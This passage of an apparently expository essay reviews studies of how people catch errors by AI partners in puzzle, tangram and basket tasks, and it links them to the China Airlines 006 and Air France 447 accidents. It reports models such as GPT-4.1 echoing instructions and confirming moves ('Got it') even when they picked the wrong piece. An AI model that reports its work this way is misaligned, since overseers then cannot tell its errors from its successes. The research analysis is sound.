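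GPT-4.1's reports as Worker were longer but often repeated the Helper's words. In one log, from a pair with a shared view, the human Helper asks GPT-4.1 to place the cream piece with horizontal lines to the right of the spiral. GPT-4.1 replies that it has placed the cream piece with horizontal lines to the right of the spiral. The Helper then tells it to rotate the piece 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the Helper asks for the same piece, GPT-4.1 reports the placement in the same way, and the Helper again has to tell it to rotate the piece.

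The report matched the instruction exactly, so a Helper without the snapshot would have had no reason to object. When a caller reads back a telephone number, the repetition is good evidence of understanding, because getting the digits right is the whole task. But a Worker can copy the words "the cream piece with horizontal lines" into a message whichever piece it has picked up, so the Helper can tell from them that the instruction arrived but not how the Worker interpreted it.

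The second request to rotate the piece also shows that the first correction had not become common ground. A human partner would probably have remembered it, or at least asked whether to turn the piece again. With GPT-4.1, the Helper needed to see the board as much in the later puzzle as in the earlier one. Poelitz and colleagues found that Helpers kept making repairs throughout the four puzzles when they could see the board, even though GPT-4.1 asked fewer clarification questions as the puzzles went on.

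### Coordinates and piece numbers

Human Helpers who could not see the board made some effort to prevent misunderstandings, and tended to write very precisely from the start. One described a piece as having a clockwise spiral that began at the centre of the tile, and gave its position both as the top left and as "Row 1, column 1". This may be one reason the number of words did not rise. Helpers who could see the board used fewer words as the puzzles went on, while those who could not kept writing about as much as before.

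Participants also adopted the model's way of naming pieces. The code that moved the pieces required GPT-4.1 to refer to each one by number, and GPT-4.1 included these numbers in its messages, such as when it reported placing the yellow checkerboard piece, "ID 10". Participants couldn't see the numbers anywhere else, but some began to use them. One wrote "put ID0 on 0,0". Some asked GPT-4.1 for a list of the pieces and their numbers, and others tried to remember the numbers from one puzzle to the next. Helpers without a view seemed to use numbers more over time, but the increase was not statistically significant.

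Each number identifies exactly one of the 24 pieces, so it is clear which piece the Helper is asking for. But she cannot see the pieces, so she has to trust GPT-4.1's description to know whether a numbered piece is the one she wants. If the model has mistaken an anticlockwise spiral for a clockwise one, she will ask for the wrong piece.

Coordinates can also be misread. GPT-4.1 called the top left square (0, 0), whereas the participant with the spiral called it row 1, column 1. In one of GPT-4.1's messages, (1, 0) is the square to the right of the spiral, but a person who expects the row to come first would look below the spiral. A snapshot would expose this mix-up immediately, but without one, both partners could keep using the same numbers for different squares.

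People adapted to GPT-4.1's terms much more than it adapted to theirs. Most of the expressions people used for pieces also appeared in the model's messages, but only the model used most of its expressions. Two people who keep discussing the same figures shorten the names they use, as the pairs with "stair climber" did, but GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have been enough.

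### Who was checking whom

The higher success rate with a view does not by itself show that seeing the board helps people catch an AI's mistakes, because Poelitz and colleagues pooled sessions with a human Helper and sessions with GPT-4.1 as the Helper. GPT-4.1 was the Helper in half of the sessions, and in those the person always saw the board and only GPT-4.1's view varied. The view might have helped mainly by letting GPT-4.1 correct people.

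Only the 20 people who played the Helper were checking an AI. In the logs with a view, both human Helpers and GPT-4.1 as Helper made many repairs. The view therefore probably helped in both roles, but the combined test cannot show how much it helped in each.

The comparison of clarifications and repairs does separate the roles, but its statistics are flawed. Poelitz and colleagues report a U of 612.5 for GPT-4.1 as Worker and 433 for the human Helpers. Comparing ten people with ten others gives only 100 comparisons, so U cannot exceed 100. The researchers later listed 44 sessions for this data set, four more than the number of participants, but even eleven people in each group would give a maximum of only 121. The test must have treated puzzles or messages as if each came from a different pair. Comparing 40 puzzles with 40 others would fit the reported numbers, because U would then have a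 maximum of 1,600 and an expected value of 800.

Four puzzles by the same pair are not four independent pieces of evidence, because someone who rarely asks questions in one puzzle will probably ask few in the next. If *ρ* is the correlation between puzzles by the same pair, the variance of the pair's average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1)*ρ*

The study does not give *ρ*. If it were 0.5, the factor would be 2.5, and 40 puzzles would give only as much information as 16 independent ones. Poelitz and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for GPT-4.1 and below 0.0001 for the human Helpers. After the correction, those limits would rise to roughly 0.10 and 0.014, so the drop in people's clarifications and repairs would probably remain significant, but the drop in GPT-4.1's might not.

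Some of the trends over time are also weaker than they look. For instance, Poelitz and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 as Helper used significantly fewer words from puzzle to puzzle when it had no view (F(1, 28) = 3.91, p < 0.05), but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06.

The counts depend on another language model, GPT-5.2, which labelled each message separately as a presentation, clarification, repair or acceptance. A repair is easy to recognise when a Helper who can see the board writes that a piece is wrong. A Helper who cannot see the board may reword an instruction as a precaution, which looks much like a new instruction. GPT-5.2 may therefore have missed more repairs when the Helper could not see the board, which would exaggerate the difference between the conditions.

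### Fewer repairs, or fewer errors noticed

Poelitz and colleagues think clarifications and repairs dropped because the pair put less effort into avoiding errors when no visible errors prompted them to. But the same drop could occur if people tried just as hard and noticed fewer errors, since a Helper can repair only the errors she knows about.

The researchers' next study, reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), helps to separate these explanations. It used recorded conversations in which a person had instructed GPT-4.1 without seeing the board. The 210 new participants saw the target and read each conversation up to one of GPT-4.1's replies. They then estimated how likely it was that GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece, and said what they would do next as the Helper. One group saw only the original messages, and another also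 saw the board.

The moves came from the first two puzzles, and GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece in only 36 percent of them. (Over all the recorded turns that the researchers scored, it was right 53 percent of the time.)

| | Board hidden | Board visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong moves accepted | 78.3% | 30.1% |
| Right moves accepted | 79.0% | 64.8% |
| Estimated chance that the piece was right | 77.6 out of 100 | 53.7 out of 100 |
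| Would tell the Worker to change or undo the move | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| Would give a more specific instruction | 9.7% | 22.0% |
| Would ask the Worker to explain or verify | 7.1% | 10.1% |

Participants who couldn't see the board accepted nearly four out of five moves, whether the moves were right or wrong. They had no way to tell the two apart from the messages. Seeing the board made participants much less likely to accept wrong moves (overreliance), but it also increased how often they rejected right ones (underreliance), from 21 to 35 percent. Some may have rejected a right move because an earlier mistake was still on the board.

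On balance, seeing the board helped. Out of 100 such moves, participants would have made the right decision on about 68 with the board visible, compared with about 42 with it hidden.

Missing evidence could therefore explain the drop in repairs by itself. Every participant had to judge the move, so nobody could skip the check to save effort, yet participants without a view objected to only about 22 percent of wrong moves, compared with 70 percent for those with one. Helpers without a view would make far fewer corrections even if they were just as diligent.

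But the missing view doesn't explain everything. A person who cannot see the board can still ask which piece the Worker has placed, and has more reason to ask than someone who can see it. Yet the participants without a view would have asked for an explanation or verification after only 7 percent of moves, slightly less often than those with a view. They do not seem to have realized how many pieces were wrong, since they thought about three quarters were right when about a third were.

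The group that could not see the board also rated the conversations more highly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 4.08 for how smooth the interaction was and 3.98 for whether the pair were on the same page, compared with 3.00 and 2.95 from the group that could see the board. Both groups rated the same conversations, so the higher ratings came from not seeing the mistakes.

In this study, the researchers averaged each participant's answers before comparing the groups, which avoids the problem with the earlier U values. However, the participants were more like overhearers than Helpers, because they read conversations that other people had already had and their choices changed nothing. Schober and Clark found that overhearers understand less than the person being addressed, so a real Helper might catch more errors. Both groups had this disadvantage, so the difference between their acceptance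 rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

The formula for a four-move task gives an idea of how such rates could affect a whole puzzle. Suppose that each move is wrong with probability 0.64, as in these recordings, and that every objection to a wrong move leads to the right piece. With the board hidden, the catch rate is 0.22 and all four pieces end up right about 6 percent of the time. With the board visible, the catch rate is 0.70 and all four end up right about 43 percent of the time. These estimates are optimistic, since GPT-4.1 often failed to act on corrections, and they assume that no objection ever spoils a right move. With an error rate of 0.1 per move, the same catch rates would give 72 and 89 percent, a smaller gap, so seeing the board matters more with a partner that makes many mistakes.

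A third group could not see the board, but read GPT-4.1's original messages with a precise description of the chosen piece added. They accepted 57 percent of wrong moves and still accepted 79 percent of right ones. This supports the idea that repeating the Helper's words was part of the problem, because people could now compare a description of the actual piece with the target. However, they accepted almost twice as many wrong moves as the group that could see the board.

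### The same instructions with later models

Poelitz and colleagues had warned from the start that their findings might apply only to GPT-4.1, which was nearly a year and a half old when the September 2026 study compared it with newer models. They gave the recorded instructions to GPT-4.1 again, and to GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Each model received the conversation so far, the board and the pieces, and produced a single reply.

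| Model | Right piece, when shown images | Right piece, when given a text description | Asked for clarification, when shown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.9% | 66.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 | 58.4% | 71.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 70.1% | 6.2% |

The percentages for choosing the right piece count only the turns on which a model placed a piece. Newer models chose better, but GPT-5.5 was still wrong on a third of its placements from images. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did much better when a text description of the board and pieces replaced the images. So some of GPT-4.1's mistakes in the original puzzles probably came from misreading the picture, which has little to do with common ground. The Helper still needs to catch these mistakes, and a message that repeats her own words won't reveal them.

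GPT-5 asked for clarification most often, especially when a question could have prevented an error. It asked on 22 percent of the turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11 percent where the Worker had chosen the right one. It still asked nothing on more than three quarters of the turns with errors. GPT-5.5 made fewer mistakes but asked much less often, and its questions were not noticeably better targeted.

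In these replays, nobody answered the models' questions and the conversation went no further, so the results do not show whether GPT-5 and a person would have solved more puzzles together, or how people would have reacted to being asked more often. When GPT-4.1 was replayed, it chose the same piece as in the original conversation 86 percent of the time, which suggests that the method reproduces single moves fairly well.

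Poelitz and colleagues also changed the recorded material to find out what makes the models hold back. When they made the instructions increasingly vague, ending with "Place the next piece", all three models placed fewer pieces, and the two newer ones held back far more than GPT-4.1. When they kept the instruction the same but added look-alike pieces to the Worker's set, the models made many more mistakes but, when working from images, placed pieces as readily as before. The models' stated uncertainty also hardly rose. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be right, they often moved their highest estimate to one look-alike instead of spreading the probability among the look-alikes.

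A Helper can reread "Place the next piece" and see that it is vague, but she can't tell from rereading whether a description fits several similar pieces, because only the Worker can see the 24 pieces. If the Worker places one of the look-alikes without asking and repeats the Helper's description when reporting the move, the Helper has no reason to suspect that another piece also fit.

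## Whether talking to a language model can replace seeing what it does

Pairs in which one person could not see the other's workspace avoided most errors by talking until both were satisfied. A language model could do the same if it asked when a request was unclear, confirmed only what it had understood or done, and kept following the corrections it was given. Its partner would also have to make the effort to ask questions and correct it.

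### How often models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) put GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, in the place of a human expert. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which the expert gave someone emotional support, taught them English, or tried to persuade them to donate to charity. For each of the expert's messages, GPT-3.5 generated its own version from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled clarification requests, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already understood), and messages that only acknowledged, such as "I see", in both versions.

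GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the experts' to contain one of these acts. As a teacher, it asked for clarification in 0.6 percent of its messages, compared with 3.8 percent for the human teachers. As a supporter or persuader, it never asked. The experts also rarely asked, since most messages don't call for it, so a model could ask more often than the teachers and still miss every real ambiguity.

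The researchers therefore also measured whether the model asked in the same places as the people, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model and the person agree on whether to ask, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For clarification requests in the teaching conversations, kappa was 0.004. Two good teachers would also sometimes differ on where to ask, but they would presumably agree more than that.

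With a prompt designed to fix the problem, follow-up questions in the support conversations rose from 11 percent of GPT-3.5's messages to 42 percent, well above the human supporters' 28 percent. Clarification requests reached only 1.2 percent, and the model still didn't make them where people had.

Shaikh and colleagues partly blame preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies people choose when they compare several. Their comparison of two Mistral models, one with this training and one without, gives only mixed support. Follow-up questions were rarer with the training (16 percent against 20), but acknowledgements were more common (19 percent against 12).

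In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real use from Bing Chat and WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI models. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. They had GPT-4o-mini label each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with their own on a sample.

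The models in their study asked for clarification about as often as people in the same role. The models clarified in 2 percent of their turns, as did the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ. The headline figure, that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, compares the models with their own users, who clarified in 6 percent of turns.

Models and human assistants differed more in how often things went wrong. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with a model and in 3 percent with a human assistant. Models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain some of this gap. Still, the models seem to have asked too few questions at two per hundred turns, though that rate seems to have been enough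 for the human assistants.

### Whether one misunderstanding leads to another

In WildChat, users opened with an attempt to deal with a misunderstanding, for example by correcting or rewording a request, 12 percent of the time. When they did, their next turn was another such attempt 30 percent of the time. In Bing Chat, the two rates were 8 and 32 percent.

One misunderstanding may have caused the next, but these figures could also arise if it didn't. Suppose that 40 percent of conversations are difficult, with a 30 percent chance of a correction on every turn, and that the rest have no corrections. The chance of a correction on the first turn is then 12 percent (0.4 × 0.3). A correction can only happen in a difficult conversation, so after one, the chance of another on the next turn is 30 percent. An early correction is a useful warning either way, but preventing it helps with later turns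 only if it was a cause of the later trouble.

Shaikh and colleagues used such warnings to build a test called RIFTS. They trained a model to predict, from a user's request alone, how the user would continue the conversation, then picked 1,740 requests from those it predicted correctly and most confidently. Some requests call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question and some for a plain answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, gave a plain answer 96 percent of the time when one was called for, but asked a question 2 percent of the time when they should have.

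Some of these judgments are debatable. RIFTS counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, though many people who type it would probably be happy with a list of causes. But the score is too low for a few such cases to explain.

The researchers then added an instruction to ask, but only where their predictor indicated that the user would need it. With this instruction, a small Llama model scored 54 percent overall, while the models without it averaged 23 percent. The predictor was trained on data from the same collection as the test, which probably inflated the score. The result still suggests that the models were able to ask but were poor at judging when to.

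Wu and colleagues try to train that sense directly. If training scores each reply by itself, a question looks bad, because it leaves the task undone. Their method, *CollabLLM* (2025), simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and scores the whole conversation:

reward for a reply = E[ R(whole conversation | user's goal) ]

R is the score, and E is the average over the simulated continuations. A question gets a high reward if the answer leads to a better result, and a low one if it only adds a turn. The model can learn when to ask this way only if the simulated users misunderstand and explain themselves much as real users do.

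### Agreeing on names

People who cannot see each other's work also save effort by settling on short names, like "stair climber" for a tangram figure. When both partners use a name and keep getting the right result, each has evidence that they mean the same figure.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether people can do this with GPT-5. Each pair had ten tangrams and 50 turns, so every figure came up five times. On each turn, one partner described a figure in a single message and the other picked the figure they thought it was. Both then saw the intended figure and the one picked, and swapped roles. The final data came from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person.

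| Pair | Right choices, first to last round | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 falling to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to 70% | 30 in the last round |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 falling to 56 |

A person and GPT-5 still chose wrongly almost a third of the time in the last round, although both had seen the outcome of every choice. A lack of evidence about what the partner had done cannot explain these errors.

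Part of the trouble was that people talking to people mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described triangles and angles. GPT-5 also made poor use of the feedback when it was describing figures to a person. Every other combination of partners reused more words from descriptions that had worked than from ones that had failed, but GPT-5 with a human partner did not.

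In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. When it played with people, its messages became as short as those in human pairs. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. Participants thought this version was human 59 percent of the time, so a partner could evidently seem natural and still be hard to understand.

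The tangram players could not ask each other anything, but partners in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) could type as much as they liked. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher had to pick them out from a larger set and put them in the same order. They did this four times, keeping their roles. The model was GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

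| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80%, rising to over 90% |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | The lowest at the start, with no improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85%, then falling by about 15 points a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92%, falling to 77% |

GPT-5.2 asked questions far more readily than GPT-3.5, but how often it asked still had little to do with whether a question was needed. Its instructions suggested confirming when necessary, but as matcher it constantly repeated the director's whole description and added a question, in some sessions at the end of every message. In one conversation it asked a human director whether a rabbit basket had little feet, then asked again about the same basket in the next round. When two copies worked together, the matcher sometimes asked a question, received a suitable answer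 and still chose the wrong basket.

In one conversation, the human matcher tries hard to resolve misunderstandings by talking. GPT-5.2 describes a bucket-shaped basket, and the matcher points out that two baskets fit. GPT-5.2 explains the difference, and the matcher finds the right one. In the next round, identifying the same basket takes four more questions. In the third round, GPT-5.2 describes the wrong basket, and the matcher, who cannot know this, types "done". In the fourth, it describes a basket that is already in place. The matcher objects, and GPT-5.2 replies "Got it" but then confirms the wrong basket. Zeng and colleagues noticed that other matchers asked similar questions at first but then seemed to give up.

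Some of this decline has causes other than a failure of common ground. In later rounds GPT-5.2 sometimes lost its place and described baskets out of order. It also had the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, whereas a person could remember what the baskets looked like.

Researchers from both teams ran a follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), in which they gave the models the earlier pictures and corrected some of the code. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5 then both achieved high accuracy, so the set-up probably caused much of the decline in accuracy between copies in the first basket study. The follow-up had no human participants, so it does not show how much the same faults hurt the people who worked with GPT-5.2.

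The follow-up also suggests that differences in the prompts explain why GPT-5's messages became short in one study and GPT-5.2's did not in the other. When told to be informative but concise, both models in the follow-up stayed wordy, at about 1,250 words per round for GPT-5.2 and 710 for GPT-5.5. When told to cut their descriptions to a word or two in later rounds, they used 63 and 76 percent fewer words, and GPT-5.5 stayed accurate (97.5 percent) with names like "tall cylinder". The two prompts differed in other ways, so the instruction to be brief may not account for the whole reduction.

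People shorten a name as they become confident that their partner will understand it. A model told to be brief shortens names regardless, so a short name from a model is weaker evidence of shared understanding than one from a person. Some of the models' short names, such as "dark round basket", fitted more than one basket.

### Whether people bother to correct a machine

A conversation with a model also depends on the person. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot that often gave strange replies. Some participants read the replies on a screen. Others sat across from a person who heard the replies through an earpiece and spoke them aloud. Some participants in each group knew that a machine had produced the words, and the rest did not.

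People made fewer attempts to repair misunderstandings when they knew the words came from a machine, and also when they read them on a screen. Both conditions apply to someone who types to an AI agent. *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary from the London School of Economics, also reports the effect of knowing, but it disagrees with the paper about the human body, which it says made no difference.

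The chat logs suggest that this reluctance has limits, since users of WildChat and Bing Chat often corrected the models. They presumably wanted the answers for something, whereas little depended on what Cleverbot said. Most of what a chat model does is also in the message on the screen, so users can see a mistake and only have to be willing to correct it. When an agent works out of sight, users also need a way to see its mistakes.

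### Messages in a kitchen where everyone can see

Even if talking to an AI is a poor substitute for seeing what it does, it might still help people who can already see it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a cooking game in which a person and an AI agent make burgers under a time limit. Each could see everything the other did and carried. The agent followed fixed rules so that it could act quickly, while GPT-4o mini adjusted its plans and wrote its messages. The 68 participants were split into four groups that differed in who could send messages. Every participant played with two versions of the agent, one of which also tried to infer the person's habits and intentions.

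| Who could send messages | Average best score, basic agent | Average best score, agent that inferred intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| The person | 176 | 169 |
| The agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

Teams did best with no messages and worst when both partners could send them. The gap was about the value of one burger, 15 to 25 points. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. They said that messages added to their workload and that they watched what the agent did instead. A few found the agent's messages useful for avoiding a job it had already started.

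The design made talking unusually awkward. Participants steered with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send one of 11 ready-made messages, while the beef could catch fire. In a slower task, sending messages might not interrupt the work and might help more. The experiment also had no version with the agent hidden, so it cannot show how useful the messages would have been to people who couldn't see the agent. It does show that people chose to rely on sight when they had it. Poelitz and colleagues suspected the same of their puzzle pairs, who may have used phrases their partner might not understand because they would see any mistake on the board.

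The agent that inferred intentions did not raise scores significantly, but participants felt that it understood them better. As with the ratings of GPT-4.1's conversations, feeling understood did not reliably indicate better results.

### What a model's "got it" is worth

Some researchers would object to describing any of this as a model building common ground, even badly. On the account that runs from Lewis to Clark, common ground consists of partners' beliefs about each other's beliefs. If a language model has no beliefs and means nothing by its words, as several philosophers and linguists argue, then its "got it" is just the kind of text that tends to follow an instruction, not an expression of understanding. In their 2025 paper, Shaikh and colleagues count grounding acts but caution that this does not imply the model genuinely understands. Zeng and colleagues likewise doubt that GPT-5.5's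 short names came from anything like human common ground.

The opposing view starts from doubts that people need to work out what their partners believe. Jones and colleagues cite psychologists who think partners can come to share names through habit, priming and simple social rules instead. If those are enough for people, they could be enough for a machine, and what matters is whether the partners act together successfully and fix what goes wrong. The two copies of GPT-5 reached 99 percent accuracy with stable descriptions. Jones and colleagues conclude that either the model has some capacity to reason about a partner's mind, or forming conventions doesn't require that capacity.

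Copies of one model are a doubtful test because they begin so alike that they could agree without keeping track of each other. The copies of GPT-5 started at only 56 percent accuracy, though, so they must have built on what happened during the game. But when Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, accuracy was much lower. With GPT-5.2 directing Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it fell from 92 to 50 percent over four rounds. They ran each combination only once or twice, so this is only a hint that the copies did well largely because they were alike.

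Pairs of a person and a model have not met the looser standard either. In these experiments, they remained much less accurate than pairs of people, and a correction in one round often did not carry over to the next.

For somebody who wants to catch errors, it may not matter which side is right about belief. A smoke alarm believes nothing, yet its ringing is good evidence of smoke, because it rings far more often with smoke than without. The same holds for "got it":

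odds that the move is right, after "got it" = odds before × P("got it" | right) / P("got it" | wrong)

In an invented example, 70 percent of moves are right. A careful human partner might say "got it" after 95 percent of right moves and 30 percent of wrong ones, having noticed a problem with the rest. Hearing "got it" from this partner raises the chance that the move is right from 70 to 88 percent. If a model says it after 95 percent of right moves and 90 percent of wrong ones, the chance rises only to 71 percent. Confirmation from any model that confirms nearly everything is similarly weak evidence, whether or not the model has beliefs.

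The belief account does help explain why people trust a stranger's "got it". They assume the stranger reasons roughly as they do and would notice the same gaps. That assumption is much less safe with a model, so a person needs a record of how often the model's confirmations turned out to be true. To compile one, somebody has to look at what the model did.

Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, distinguish forms of human-AI work by who has to fix what goes wrong. In one-shot assistance, a person sends a request, receives a result and fixes it afterwards. In weak collaboration, they go through many rounds of revision, but the person still has to work out what went wrong and steer the model back. In grounded collaboration, the system shows its assumptions and makes mismatches easier to see, so the person and the system share the repairs. By this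 scheme, the long exchanges about baskets were weak collaboration, however many questions GPT-5.2 asked.

The scheme comes from interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners. The interviews are evidence of how these people experience working with models and of what their teams try: narrowing the task, having the model restate its assumptions or report its uncertainty, and building in ways to undo things. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that these measures make collaboration more stable, and that collaboration breaks down when it looks more like a partnership than its grounding can support. They did not measure how models performed under any of the three structures. Restating assumptions most needs testing, because GPT-4.1's restatements gave its Helpers so little information.

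## Cockpits in which the autopilot, or the other pilot, acts unseen

Pilots have worked with autopilots for decades, at far greater risk than the laboratory pairs, who could at worst misplace a block. After an accident, investigators can use flight recorders to reconstruct second by second what moved the controls, including movements that people in the cockpit did not notice at the time. In 1985 a captain lost track of what his autopilot was doing, and in 2009 a copilot lost track of what another copilot was doing.

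### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles was flying at 41,000 feet. The autopilot had flown it for nearly all of the ten hours since take-off. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how light turbulence made the airspeed fluctuate. The automatic throttle system reduced thrust, then increased it again at 10:11:10 Pacific time. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not, and it flamed out about a minute and a half later.

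Because there was more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots learn to counter this mainly with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, by at most about 23 degrees, and it needed more of this correction as the aircraft slowed.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | Engine 4 is giving little thrust |
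| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | Engine 4 has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | The captain is trying to lower the nose through the autopilot |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

Until almost 10:14, the aircraft seemed to be flying normally apart from its falling speed. The attitude indicator, which displays bank and pitch, showed the wings level or tilted very slightly to the left. The heading had changed by only about four degrees. According to the NTSB, only the control wheel and the airspeed showed that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not normally include the wheel in his instrument scan, and he was not holding it.

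The captain was watching the airspeed and had not noticed the bank. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to the centre within four seconds, which removed the correction that had been opposing the roll. During the next half minute the aircraft rolled over and fell 10,000 feet. The crew thought their attitude indicators had failed, although all three showed the same thing. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

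The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, but also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

### What a human pilot would have mentioned

The psychologist Donald Norman discussed this accident in *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990). He asks readers to imagine that the captain had given the controls to his first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain still would not be flying the aircraft himself. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further to the left would have remarked on it, and the captain would have wanted to know why. Norman concludes that the fault lay in the feedback, not the automation. The autopilot made the corrections a person might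 have made, but without the comments that normally go with them.

The recorder data show that the wheel had turned 20 degrees to the left by 10:13:10. If somebody had mentioned it then, the captain would have had 100 seconds before the point at which he disconnected the autopilot. A warning when the autopilot reached its limit would have given him 67 seconds, with the aircraft still almost level. His training manual gave a simple remedy for an engine failure on autopilot, which was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred. If he had looked at the wheel, he would have known what its position meant.

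The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was banking right only after the captain had disconnected the autopilot, when the aircraft was already on its side. The captain remembered concentrating on his attitude indicator to correct the bank. The remark may have prompted him to look there, although he could also feel the aircraft rolling by then.

The NTSB thought that the captain should have disconnected the autopilot as soon as the engine failed to respond. He would then have had to make the corrections himself and would probably have noticed how large they were. Norman and the NTSB agree about what the captain was missing, but flying by hand would have left him less attention for everything else. Norman's remedy would let the autopilot keep flying while the captain dealt with the engine. It is also more realistic than asking pilots to monitor better, since the NTSB's own review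 of research and past accidents found that people make poor monitors.

The hidden correction explains how the aircraft came so close to a loss of control without anybody noticing, but not why the captain missed a bank to the right of 20, then 40, then 60 degrees. The attitude indicator showed the growing bank for the last 52 seconds before the disconnection, but the captain did not look at it, even though it was next to the airspeed indicator. The NTSB attributes this to distraction. A spoken comment might have helped even then, because a person can hear a comment while looking at something else.

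Norman's argument also depends on the first officer actually making the remark. Human partners do not always do this.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A330 pilots steer with sidesticks, short levers beside their seats. The two sidesticks are not mechanically linked, so when one pilot moves his, the other pilot's stays still. In a 747, the two pilots' controls move together.

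The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot on the right was flying, and the more experienced one on the left was monitoring. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, gives the sequence of events in universal time.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flying pilot said "I have the controls" and began pulling the nose up while he struggled to keep the wings level. The pitch rose from its cruise value of about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees. He did not tell his colleague what he was trying to do. The monitoring pilot was reading out messages about failed systems, none of which stated that the airspeed readings were unreliable.

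The monitoring pilot noticed the climb within about half a minute of the disconnection. "According to all three you're climbing," he said, and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot then went back to working out what had failed. The BEA thinks he probably took the lower pitch as a sign that his colleague would correct the flight path.

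At 2:10:51, a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The flying pilot increased thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, then began to fall. At 2:11:37, the monitoring pilot took over the controls, but his colleague took them back almost at once without saying so. When the captain returned a few seconds later, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and none of the pilots had identified the stall.

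The BEA concluded that one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with a sidestick. Flying at night in cloud also made it harder to keep track of the aircraft's attitude. The monitoring pilot may therefore not have known how hard his colleague was pulling when a first, brief stall warning sounded, and may have dismissed the warning for that reason. The BEA makes these points in its analysis, but its list of findings does not mention the visibility of the sidesticks.

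### What linked sidesticks could have changed

There are good reasons not to put much of the blame on the sidesticks. Both pilots had displays of the aircraft's attitude, and the monitoring pilot noticed the climb without seeing his colleague's hand. An A330 also gives a spoken "dual input" warning when both pilots move their sidesticks at once, but this would not have revealed the early nose-up inputs, because only one pilot was making them.

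Pilots can miss an error even when their controls are linked. On China Airlines 006, the control wheel turned in front of both pilots for more than two minutes, and neither acted on it. A control column moving back towards a pilot's lap may be harder to overlook than a slowly turning wheel, but a distracted pilot could miss that too.

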